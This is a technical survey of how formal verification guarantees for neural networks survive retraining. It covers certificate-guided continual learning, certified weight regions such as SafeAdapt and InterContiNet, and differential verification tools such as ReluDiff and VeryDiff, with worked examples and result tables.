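Reusing an old proof makes it less work to check whether a new version still meets the specification, but it doesn't make the new version more likely to pass. Pham and Sun's method, certified continual learning, uses the old proof, stored as a certificate, to guide each retraining so that the verified properties are likely to survive. They also retrained two networks four times in a row against the same properties, so their results show what can happen over successive versions that all pass.

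### Catastrophic forgetting

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce errors on the training data. If that data contains only new material, errors on the old material don't affect the updates, even though the model uses the same weights for both.

In one of the chains, a network learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. After each round of ordinary retraining, Pham and Sun tested it on all the digits it had met so far. Its accuracy was 48.1% on four digits, 30.9% on six, 24.6% on eight and 19.5% on ten. A network that perfectly recognised the two newest digits and no others would score about 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. Each retraining had therefore removed almost all of the network's ability to recognise earlier digits. All 25 verified properties failed at the first retraining.

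### Training with the certificate

The certificate gives a range for every neuron. Certified continual learning uses these ranges in four steps:

- **Synthetic data.** The method draws random inputs from the region that each certificate covers, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new training data. Pham and Sun used only 5 to 10 samples per certificate, because such samples differ from real data and could distort what the network learns.
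- **A penalty.** When a training input lies in a certified region, every neuron whose value leaves its range adds a penalty, equal to the squared distance from the middle of the range. With a range of 0 to 10, a value of 10.1 adds 5.1², or about 26, and a value of 9.9 adds nothing.
- **Re-verification.** The method checks whether the old ranges still hold, layer by layer. If they don't, a verifier tries to prove the property again. If it succeeds, the new ranges replace the old ones.
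- **Clipping.** If the proof fails, the method changes the biases, which are the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, to bring the neurons back into their ranges.

Some retrainings also add neurons. The new neurons receive values from the old ones but send nothing back, so they can't change what the old neurons compute. A second penalty discourages changes to the old weights.

The method can still fail to preserve a property, because a single bias value must work for every certificate at once. If no value does, the method drops a certificate. Pham and Sun prove only that the certificates left at the end are valid.

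### Repairing an ACAS Xu network

One network needed clipping because it stopped satisfying property 3 after retraining. That property rules out "no conflict" when another aircraft is close and almost directly ahead. Pham and Sun had retrained the network on inputs from the region of property 10, where "no conflict" is the required answer.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum can lie anywhere from s₁ to s₂, and its stored range runs from l to u. The bias b then has to satisfy

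l − s₁ ≤ b ≤ u − s₂.

A bias shifts the possible values without bringing them closer together, so no bias can fit them into a stored range narrower than their spread. All five outputs had this problem. For the weak right turn, the retrained weights produced sums spread over 1.73, but the stored range was 0.35 wide.

The method then used a Craig interpolant, a statement that follows from the stored ranges and implies the property, to find a looser certificate. Here the statement was that the weak right turn scores at least 0.2880 more than "no conflict". It depends only on the top of the range for "no conflict" and the bottom of the range for the right turn, so the method could move the other two ends, and it doubled both. The table applies the formula above to the published figures.

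| | "No conflict" | Weak right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Stored range | −3.3497 to 1.7532 | 2.0411 to 2.3862 |
| Bias must be at least | −0.1272 | 1.3362 |
| Bias must be at most | −1.1367 | −0.0455 |
| Widened range | −6.6994 to 1.7532 | 2.0411 to 4.7724 |
| Bias must now be at least | −3.4769 | 1.3362 |
| Bias must now be at most | −1.1367 | 2.3407 |

Both outputs now had possible biases, and the repaired network satisfied property 3. The stored ranges had changed, but the specification had not.

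In this case the widening didn't reduce the certified bound, because the upper end of the range for "no conflict" stayed at 1.7532 and the lower end of the range for the right turn stayed at 2.0411. But the definition of an interpolant doesn't require those ends to stay fixed. "The right turn scores more than 'no conflict'" is also an interpolant, because it follows from the stored ranges and implies the property. A relaxation based on that statement could let "no conflict" rise to 1.89 and the right turn fall to 1.90, which would leave a certified bound of 0.01.

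The repair probably moved the network away from the edge, because the method places each bias in the middle of its permitted interval, here about −2.31 and 1.84. With these biases, "no conflict" scores at most 0.58 and the right turn at least 2.54, so the certified bound rises from 0.29 to about 1.96. The smallest changes that restored the ranges would have left the bound at 0.29.

The network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%, probably because a bias affects every input, so lowering the score for "no conflict" in dangerous encounters also lowers it in harmless ones. When Pham and Sun widened the ranges further, accuracy dropped quickly and then levelled off. By the same calculation, widening the two ends by three times their original values, instead of one times those values, would have given a certified bound of about 7.7 but reduced accuracy.

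### One retraining

Pham and Sun tested the method on four kinds of network. They retrained 42 ACAS Xu networks as described above. An MNIST network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and a CIFAR-10 network learned five kinds of object and then five more. Each of these two networks had 25 local robustness properties, each for a different image. The fourth network predicted people's incomes from census data, and its ten properties required the prediction to stay the same if a person's gender changed. The table shows how many properties the verifier could still prove after retraining.

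| Network | Before | Ordinary retraining | With 20% of the old data | With synthetic data only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 42 |
| MNIST | 25 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Census | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The verifier is incomplete, so some of the properties it failed to prove may still be true. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary retraining preserved so little of what the model had learned before that many of the 50 properties were probably false.

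The synthetic samples alone preserved 101 of the 102 properties. Each certified region is a tiny neighbourhood of one image, so real images from the old data rarely fall inside one. Every synthetic sample does, which means the network is retrained on inputs from the same regions that verification checks. The evidence for relaxation and clipping comes from the one ACAS Xu network that needed them.

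The method added little training time (on CIFAR-10, 7 minutes 57 seconds instead of 7 minutes 26). On MNIST, the retrained network classified 74.7% of images correctly across all ten digits, compared with 46.9% after ordinary retraining, but on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse, with 33.0% compared with 37.0%. Pham and Sun explain that the ordinary network did better on the new CIFAR-10 classes because it had entirely forgotten the old ones.

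### Four retrainings

For the chains of retraining, Pham and Sun split both image collections into five pairs of classes. They verified 25 properties after training on the first pair, then retrained the network on each of the other pairs in turn. With the full method, all 25 certificates remained valid after every retraining on both collections. The table gives the percentage accuracy on all classes learned so far.

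| Classes learned | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, full method | MNIST, full method and 20% of old data | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, full method | CIFAR-10, full method and 20% of old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 91.1 | 97.8 | 38.9 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 60.1 | 93.7 | 26.9 | 40.6 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 24.6 | 44.8 | 92.3 | 22.3 | 30.4 | 38.6 |
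| 10 | 19.5 | 34.2 | 89.5 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 33.8 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the test gets harder as classes are added. Random guessing scores 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. On the same ten-digit test in the last row, the full method scored 89.5% with some old data and 34.2% without it, so most of the fall on MNIST comes from forgetting rather than from the harder test.

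The final MNIST network without old data scored 95.2% and 96.9% on the newest digits, 8 and 9. It scored 64.4% and 78.1% on 0 and 1, the digits with certificates, and 0% on every digit from 2 to 7. Accuracy on each middle pair was apparently lost as soon as the next pair arrived. A network that could classify only the certified pair and the newest pair would score at most about 67% on six digits and 50% on eight, and the actual scores in the earlier rows were 60.1% and 44.8%.

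On CIFAR-10, the difficulty of the task explains more of the fall in accuracy. Ordinary retraining with 20% of the old data had the highest final accuracy of any variant, at only 45.8%, and kept just 8 of the 25 properties. Adding the full method kept all 25 but reduced accuracy to 33.8%. Pham and Sun attribute this reduction to the penalty on leaving the certified ranges.

All five versions had 25 out of 25 certificates, so the certificates alone would not have shown any difference between them. The specification covered only the immediate surroundings of 25 images. It didn't protect even the digits shown in those images very well, since the final network misread more than a third of the 0s.

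This loss is different from migration, because accuracy isn't part of the margin. A network could keep its whole margin on the 25 images and lose accuracy on all others. But a cross-version requirement could also detect this loss, provided it compares versions only on classes both have learned. For example, a developer could require accuracy on 2 and 3 to stay within five percentage points of its level when the network first learned them. If the pattern above is right, the second retraining would have failed that test.

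Pham and Sun suggest that new data will often come with new properties, and that certifying these properties would protect more of what the network has learned. Certificates for the middle digits would probably have reduced forgetting, though the results for 0 and 1 suggest they would not have prevented it entirely. Pham and Sun advise training a new network from scratch if accuracy gets too low.

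### The margin along the chain

Pham and Sun report no margin for any version in the chains, so their experiment cannot show whether the margins shrank with retraining. Lower bounds on the margins could have been calculated from the certificates. For one image of a 1, an example certificate gives the digit 1 a score of at least 2.5819 and the digit 0 a score of at most −3.4523, so the certified lower bound on the difference is about 6.03. Repeating that subtraction for each image after each retraining would have shown how the certified bounds changed.

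There is reason to expect the bound to fall, because re-verification accepts any proof of the property and then replaces the stored ranges. A new certificate with a bound of 0.01 would be as acceptable as one with a bound of 6. The penalty doesn't prevent the fall, because it is zero everywhere inside a range and uses the new ranges once they replace the old ones.

Adding classes also gives the property more ways to fail. At first, an image of a 1 only has to score higher as a 1 than as a 0. After four retrainings, it has to score higher as a 1 than as any of the nine other digits, and the margin is the smallest of those nine differences. If the scores for 0 and 1 don't change, the margin can only stay the same or fall. If the new score for 7 reached 2.5 somewhere near that image, the certified bound would drop from 6.03 to 0.08, but the property would still hold.

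The synthetic data has the opposite effect. For a sample with two possible labels, the usual training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. The loss is about 0.64 when g is 0.1 but only 0.002 when g is 6. Training on these samples therefore increases a small lead strongly and hardly affects a large one. This might keep the margin from approaching zero but still let it fall from 20 to 6. Even keeping it away from zero is uncertain, because the training samples are random and the margin depends on the worst input.

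It is also unclear how much the results would vary, since each image collection had only one chain of four updates.

### Later experiments

The most relevant later work studies networks over more updates. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. It generates separate weights for each task, and a penalty discourages changes to the weights it generated for earlier tasks.

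They calculate a certified bound for each image by the same subtraction as above. Their theorem allows an update to change the scores by up to half of this bound. The limit is half the bound because the correct score may fall while a rival rises by the same amount. Like the theorem behind IVAN, this one measures change from the current version, so it doesn't limit the total fall over a long series of updates.

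As stated, the theorem also measures the change only at the original image, although the bound covers a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the correct label leads by 1 everywhere within a distance of 1 from the image, and an update changes the lead to 1 − 3x, where x is the position relative to the image. The lead is unchanged at the image itself but falls to −2 at x = 1. To preserve robustness, the limit on the change has to apply throughout the neighbourhood.

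Krukowski and colleagues measured verified accuracy after each task, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under small changes. With their preferred training method, verified accuracy stayed close to ordinary accuracy. But it reflects only how many images pass, so it can stay constant while the margins by which they pass shrink.

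They also measured forgetting by comparing the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy just after the network learned it. On a series of ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 kinds of object, SHIELD's accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 34 percentage points, compared with 13 for a competing method. However, SHIELD was much more robust, with 60.9% accuracy under a strong attack compared with the other method's 36.6%.

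*Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) certifies performance directly by calculating, after each task, an upper limit on the network's expected error on new data. This statistical guarantee about average performance can't replace a proof for every input in a region, but it covers the kind of performance loss that the 25 MNIST certificates missed.

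*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs certificates for systems that move through space. It starts with a controller proven to avoid certain unsafe areas, then adds five new obstacles. The method keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around each obstacle. Inside the box, it first tries to repair only the certificate, then adjusts the controller as well, and retrains within the box as a last resort. It succeeded in every case, with an average loss of 16.2% of the original reward. Each obstacle also added to the specification, so some of that loss may come from having to go around the new obstacles.

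Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, kept the old safety requirement fixed but tested only one update. They trained agents on small grids, then retrained them on a different layout while keeping the weights inside a certified region (see the next section). The agents remained perfectly safe on the old layout, but their reward there fell. In a game about collecting good apples and avoiding poisoned ones, it fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted retraining. In a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, it fell only from 1.00 to 0.90, while unrestricted retraining reduced it to zero. Falling into a hole ends the lake game, so staying safe also protects much of the reward, whereas an agent in the apple game can avoid every poisoned apple and still leave good ones uncollected.

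## Experiments with certified regions of weights

Certificate-guided training verifies each new version after producing it. A developer can instead certify a region of weights in advance and keep every later update inside it. Every version in the region then meets the specification, so nobody has to verify it again. Wei and Liu's interval networks work this way, but with ranges set by a rule of thumb. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest region they can certify, to give later training as much freedom as possible.

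### Safe updates and safe regions

Their specification requires the expected error rate on an old task to stay at or below a limit, δ. They call an update method δ-safe if every version it produces meets this limit, whatever new data it receives, even data chosen to do harm. The starting version must already meet the limit, because the new data might be empty. A method that never changes the weights is δ-safe too, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the network learns anything.

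A locally invariant domain is a connected set of weights (all in one piece) that contains the current version and in which every point meets the limit. It leaves room for learning, and a larger domain can contain a version that performs better on a new task.

Finding the largest domain is intractable, because it can have any shape in a space with one dimension per weight, and the limit has to hold at every point. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore consider only simple shapes. A box gives each weight its own range. A zonotope has parallel faces like a box but can slant, so it can allow a large rise in one weight only if another weight falls. Their algorithms use boxes.

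To check a box, the method runs each example through the network with a range for every weight and computes a range for every output. This takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. The ranges are loose, but this only makes the certified region smaller.

### Finding the largest box

An invented network with two weights shows how the search works. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 10. This specification covers every input rather than an average, but the geometry is the same. When both weights are positive, the largest output is w₁ + w₂ and the margin is 10 − w₁ − w₂. In version 0 both weights are 3, so the margin is 4.

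Suppose the box is centred on version 0 and lets w₁ move by up to a and w₂ by up to b. Its worst point is the upper corner, where the largest output is 6 + a + b, so the box is safe if a + b ≤ 4. The method combines the size of the box and the safety condition in one expression, using a multiplier λ like the one in complementary slackness:

log a + log b + λ(4 − a − b).

The primal-dual method alternates between two steps. One adjusts a and b to increase the expression. The other raises λ if the box breaks the safety condition and lowers it, though never below zero, if the box meets the condition with a margin. Neither step changes the values at a = b = 2 and λ = ½, so the largest box lets each weight range from 1 to 5.

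Since λ is positive, the safety condition holds with no slack, so the margin is zero at the corner where both weights equal 5. Whenever the safety condition limits the size of the box, making the box as large as possible reduces the certified margin to zero at its worst point, much as FANC uses up the slack in an old proof when it widens a stored box.

For real networks, the search uses the average probability the network gives to the right answer instead of the error rate, which changes in jumps and provides no slope to follow. The method then checks the finished box against the true error rate. It also saves boxes along the way, since the largest is often not the most useful. In one run, the box kept growing along weights that hardly affected the output but allowed almost no change in the weights the next task needed.

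### From a sample to the whole task

The limit applies to all future examples of the old task, but the developer has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the necessary correction. With N examples and a confidence of 1 − β, the worst error rate calculated on the sample must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

For a limit of 10% and a confidence of 99%, this works out as follows:

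- with 10,000 examples, the calculated error rate must be at most 8.5%;
- with 1,000 examples, it must be at most 5.2%;
- with 200 examples, the correction is 10.7 percentage points, so no result is good enough.

The developer can't use these examples to choose the box, or the box might fit that sample by luck. If the developer certifies 100 boxes and later uses whichever suits the new task, the guarantee has to hold for all 100 at once. Dividing β by 100 ensures this, and raises the correction for 10,000 examples from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

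### Why updates end up on the boundary

If the weights proposed during training are outside the box, the method projects them, which means replacing them with the nearest point in the box. It does this by moving each out-of-range weight to the nearest end of its range. The table shows four proposals for the two-weight network, whose box runs from 1 to 5 for each weight.

| Proposed weights | Margin as proposed | Projected weights | Margin after projection |
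|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 4 | −1 | 5 and 4 | 1 |
| 8 and 2 | 0 | 5 and 2 | 3 |
| 7 and 7 | −4 | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| 7 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 and 1 | 4 |

All four projected versions lie on the boundary of the box. Projecting weights from outside any closed region, meaning one that includes its boundary, gives a point on the boundary. If the nearest point were in the interior, a small step from it towards the proposed weights would stay inside the region and be nearer still. So if training keeps moving the weights outside the region, the method will produce one version after another on the boundary, all with a valid guarantee.

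However, the boundary of the region differs from the edge of the envelope, because the region is a set of weights and the envelope is a set of behaviours. In the example, the margin is zero along the line w₁ + w₂ = 10, which the box touches at a single corner. The version with weights 5 and 1 is at another corner but has the same margin as version 0. Weights of 4.9 and 4.9 lie inside the box but have a margin of only 0.2.

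Loose bounds can separate the two further. If the verifier counts the effect of every weight range twice, it requires 2(a + b) ≤ 4. The largest box it can certify then runs from 2 to 4 for each weight, and even the worst corner has a margin of 2.

### Keeping the first region or computing a new one

That remaining margin of 2 is safe only if the developer keeps the first box. Suppose training always pushes both weights up as far as it can. The table compares a developer who keeps the first box with one who computes a new box around each version. Both use the same specification and loose verifier.

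| Version | Margin, first box kept | Margin, new box each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |

Each version has a guarantee before its training starts, but each new box lets the next version use half of the remaining margin, as in the earlier series of last-layer updates. The weights can also move any distance, as they can when Wei and Liu rebuild their interval network.

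The first box therefore works as a cross-version requirement with version 0 as the reference, whereas computing a new box each time only enforces the specification on each version separately. A developer who wants new boxes and a guaranteed margin of 3 can compute every box against a stricter output limit of 7. This sets a floor on the margin, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use both approaches. Their basic algorithm keeps every region it has computed. A variant stores examples from old tasks and computes a new region around the latest weights if accuracy on the new task is below a target. It can do this up to seven times per task in the hardest setting. Each time, it draws 200 stored examples per old task. By the formula above, this implies a correction of 10.7 points at 99% confidence.

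The same choice arises with language models. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) states the goal of safe fine-tuning as keeping the model's loss on a set of safety examples at most ε above the original model's loss. If each fine-tuned model became the original for the next round, this would limit the increase in each round but set no fixed limit on the total.

### Why the room for learning shrinks

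When a network learns several tasks, each task gets its own region, and the next version's weights must lie in all of them. Suppose the two-weight network is now at weights 5 and 4, on the boundary of its first box, and the region for a second task lets each weight move by up to 1 in either direction. The second region runs from 4 to 6 for w₁ and from 3 to 5 for w₂. It overlaps the first box from 4 to 5 for w₁, which can therefore no longer rise, and from 3 to 5 for w₂. The overlap has an area of 2, compared with 16 for the first box.

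The overlap of several certified regions can't be larger than the smallest of them, so each added region either shrinks the set of allowed weights or leaves it unchanged. If the developer has kept examples from the old tasks, they can compute a single region for all tasks together instead of relying on the overlap.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of shrinkage in language models. A quantized model stores each weight as a short code that stands for a small range of values. The researchers kept each updated weight within its range, so rounding the updated weights gives back the original file exactly. Each update left 78–85% of the remaining room in models with 1.7 billion parameters, and 64–72% in models with 8 billion. Rounding the weights to a new file restores the room but replaces the reference version.

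Their boxes guarantee that the original file can be recovered, but guarantee nothing about behaviour. When they projected the weights from a failed training run into the box, every weight was within its range but the model was useless. Keeping weights inside a region protects behaviour only if somebody has certified the behaviour throughout that region.

### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method of this kind, InterContiNet. It places each task's box inside the previous task's box. For a new task, it first moves the centre of the box within the old one. It then sets the ranges as wide as the old box allows and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the measured accuracy.

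On a set of clothing images, InterContiNet reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Setting it to keep 95% of that accuracy guaranteed at least 90.5% for the rest of training. Setting it to keep only 5% lowered the guarantee to below 5%, but measured accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% through all five tasks. The guarantee describes the worst weights in the box, and training ended far from them. Accuracy can therefore also fall a long way towards the guarantee over successive versions while the guarantee stays the same.

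Wołczyk and colleagues compared InterContiNet with other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each split into five pairs of classes. The table shows average accuracy (%) over all pairs after training on the last one, in three settings. In the easiest setting, the network is given the pair each image comes from. In the next, it outputs one of the same two labels for every pair. In the hardest, it classifies each image into one of all ten classes.

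| Method | MNIST, pair known | MNIST, two labels | MNIST, ten classes | CIFAR-10, pair known | CIFAR-10, two labels | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 15.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0 | 76.9 | 18.9 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 11.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 97.0 | 82.8 | 49.4 | 93.0 | 77.0 | 13.9 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 19.1 |
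| All data at once | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 93.1 | 90.5 | 82.7 |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting trains the new version to imitate the old version's outputs. It offers no guarantee, but it beat InterContiNet in four of the six settings, which suggests that limiting changes in output can allow more learning than limiting changes in weights.

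InterContiNet's guarantee had no practical value on CIFAR-10 either. The chosen fraction was 10%, so the guaranteed accuracy was at most 10%, which random guessing matches or beats in every setting. The guarantee also covers only the training images, with no correction for new ones.

*HINT* (2024) extends the idea by using a hypernetwork to generate the boxes. Its guarantee against forgetting holds only while a penalty keeps the hypernetwork from changing too much, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that it is not strictly sound.

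### Images, content moderation and languages

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the MNIST test 100 times with a small convolutional network. When the network was given the pair each image came from, every continual-learning method did well. In the two harder settings, accuracy fell as tasks were added. Their method was competitive with the others, and in the two-label setting it preserved performance on the first task better. InterContiNet's ranges tended to collapse, which left little freedom for new tasks. With 15,000 stored examples, the variant that computes new regions beat A-GEM, an established method that also stores examples, in the ten-class setting.

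Training on two tasks took an average of 43 seconds with their method, including 13 seconds to compute the region. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 to compute its region, and ordinary training took 16 seconds.

The largest region was poor for learning the second task. In the ten-class setting, a box chosen only for its size allowed just 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Fixing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to 39%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the method could see some data from the second pair in advance, fix the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for learning it, and enlarge the box along the others. These figures are averages, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 points. The pattern makes sense because volume depends equally on the freedom in every weight, while a new task may need freedom in only a few.

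For CIFAR-10, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then updated only its final classifier, so the certified region covers just that classifier's weights. For text, they likewise left several companies' language models unchanged and trained a small classifier on the numerical summaries of texts that those models produced.

In the content-moderation test, the classifier learned to detect hate speech in one collection of comments. The researchers certified a region of weights around it, then retrained it on each of five other collections, using summaries from five different models. In the language-adaptation test, they retrained a classifier that detected whether English texts were positive, neutral or negative on other languages. In both tests, the certified lower limit on accuracy on the original data was well above trivial, and the measured accuracy was higher. Accuracy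 on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than after retraining without the region, and sometimes as good or better.

The comparisons on new data are hard to interpret because each test used one baseline built on one language model. A classifier may beat the baseline just because its input summaries were better. The results also don't show that the method could certify changes to a language model itself. The bounds from range arithmetic get looser with every layer, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that the early layers of a deep network would be almost frozen.

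Even with a single layer, the certified accuracy is pessimistic. The computed output ranges are exact for any one example, but the method assumes the worst weights in the box separately for each example. A real version has only one set of weights, which can't be the worst for all examples at once. This is one reason measured accuracy stays above the certified limit.

### SafeAdapt

Anisimov and colleagues apply certified regions to reinforcement learning in SafeAdapt, which the previous section introduced. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. In the frozen-lake game, for example, moving towards a neighbouring hole is unsafe. A program then lists every state that has at least one unsafe action. The specification requires the agent to rate a safe action highest in every listed state. This requirement applies to each state individually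 rather than to an average, so it needs no correction for sampling.

To find the region, the method needs a smooth measure of safety, and it uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. A higher total doesn't always mean a safer choice. Suppose the first two of three actions are safe:

- with probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the agent chooses a safe action;
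- with 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total is 0.61 but the agent chooses the unsafe one.

A threshold on the total probability of the safe actions solves this problem. If M actions are safe and their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions the threshold is ⅔, which neither example reaches, so the test also rejects some safe policies.

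SafeAdapt computes a box of weights in which the total exceeds the threshold in every listed state. It then retrains the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and clips every weight to its range after each step. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Game and method | Listed states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Reward, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
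| Frozen lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned apples, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned apples, elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned apples, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

In the apple game, all the agents had safe episodes, although agents from two of the methods would no longer have chosen the safe action in some states. Those agents happened not to visit these states, so test runs alone would not have revealed the problem. The frozen-lake agents had an easier task because one of their inputs identified the current layout.

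SafeAdapt's restriction began to reduce performance on larger lakes. On an 8 × 8 grid, its agents still chose safe actions in every listed state of the old layout, compared with 49% of states after unrestricted retraining and 79% with elastic weight consolidation. But their average reward on the new layout was 0.88, while both other methods scored 1.00. The proof guarantees safety on the old layout but does not guarantee that the region contains an agent that can complete either task.

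The method needs a finite list of states, and the agent must always take its top-rated action, because an agent that samples from its action probabilities could still choose an unsafe action. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. Anisimov and colleagues leave longer series of tasks to future work.

The reported results also show whether each choice was safe, but not how far the safe total stayed above the threshold after retraining. In a state with three safe actions, where the threshold is 75%, an agent whose safe total fell from 99% to 76% would have a perfect safety rate both before and after the update.

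## Verifying the difference between two networks

A certified region of weights covers future updates, so it has to allow for the worst of them. Once the new version exists, a developer can instead prove how much its outputs differ from the old version's on the same inputs. Researchers call this differential verification, and any limit on the change in output depends on it.

The obvious method, subtracting one version's output range from the other's, can overestimate their difference because it ignores that both versions receive the same input. For example, the small network from the first section has outputs from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges of two identical copies gives a difference between −4 and 4, even though the true difference is always zero. The subtraction allows for one copy receiving x₁ = 1 while the other receives x₁ = −1.

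Splitting the input range reduces the computed difference only slowly. With n equal pieces, it is at most 4/n, so proving a difference of at most 0.01 takes 400 pieces. Splitting each of five inputs this finely would produce about ten trillion pieces.

Self-composition, described earlier, works better because both copies receive the same input. If the combined network outputs the difference, a verifier that tracks linear expressions cancels the two halves exactly, as long as every ReLU is always on or always off. But it has to approximate any ReLU that could be either, and the errors in the two halves don't cancel. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) used such pairs as a benchmark. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested two leading verifiers of the time on such pairs. One could not prove that the outputs matched no matter how long it ran,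 and the other timed out after several hours.

### Carrying the difference from layer to layer

ReluDiff, the tool that Paulsen and colleagues built, proved the same thing in less than a second because it tracks the difference itself. Suppose a neuron has the value s in the old version and s′ in the new one, and the weight on one of its outgoing connections changes from w to w′. The value passed on then changes by

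w′s′ − ws = w′(s′ − s) + (w′ − w)s.

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the new weight. If the two networks are identical, s′ − s starts at zero because the inputs are equal, and w′ − w is always zero, so the difference stays at zero in every layer. Undecided ReLUs also cause less imprecision here, since a ReLU can shrink the difference between two numbers but can't enlarge it.

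In one example, Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of a small network to whole numbers. One neuron's weights changed from 1.9 and −2.1 to 2 and −2, and its two inputs ranged from 4 to 6 and from 1 to 5. Its weighted sum therefore rises by at least 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 and at most 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1. Analyzing the original and rounded networks separately bounded the change in the network's output between −25.76 and 22.93. ReluDiff narrowed that range to between −0.53 and 6.81.

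If the result is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the range of the input whose effect differs most between the two networks. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 842 problems in which the new network was the old one with its weights reduced from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413. For ACAS Xu property 4, it had to check about 66,000 pieces of the input region, while one of the other tools had to check over 66 million.

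*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), published later the same year, improved on ReluDiff in two ways. It uses sloping upper and lower limits for the difference at an undecided ReLU, where ReluDiff often used fixed ones, and this preserves some information about how the difference depends on the inputs. It also gives some of these differences their own symbols, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. The table shows how each step narrowed the computed limits on the change in output for one small network.

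| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping limits only | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, both improvements | −1.65 | 1.18 |

### Differential zonotopes

VeryDiff, a newer tool presented in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), applies the same idea to zonotopes. Its zonotopes describe neuron values, whereas those in the previous section described weights. Each value is a constant plus multiples of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1.

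For example, suppose a ReLU receives an input x between −1 and 1. Its output can be written as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e, where the unknown e covers the error of replacing the ReLU with a straight line. An identical second network gets its own unknown, e′, because the verifier approximates it separately. Subtracting the two expressions leaves 0.25e − 0.25e′, which could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

VeryDiff therefore computes a third zonotope for the difference. It updates this zonotope with ReluDiff's rule for weights and additional rules for ReLUs. In the example, the difference starts at zero and stays there. All three zonotopes share their unknowns, so the verifier can combine information about each network with information about the difference. If it can't prove the property, it halves one of the input ranges and tries again. This splitting does not guarantee an answer, so VeryDiff is incomplete.

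### Three kinds of equivalence

Pruning and retraining almost always change a network's outputs a little, so a developer has to decide which changes to accept. VeryDiff can check three conditions:

- **ε-equivalence:** on every specified input, the outputs of the two networks differ by less than ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** on every specified input, both networks give the highest score to the same class.
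- **δ-Top-1 equivalence:** the networks choose the same class on every specified input where the first network's confidence is at least δ, which must be at least 50%.

Confidence here is the probability the network's softmax function computes from the scores. Athavale and colleagues introduced the idea of restricting a property to confident inputs.

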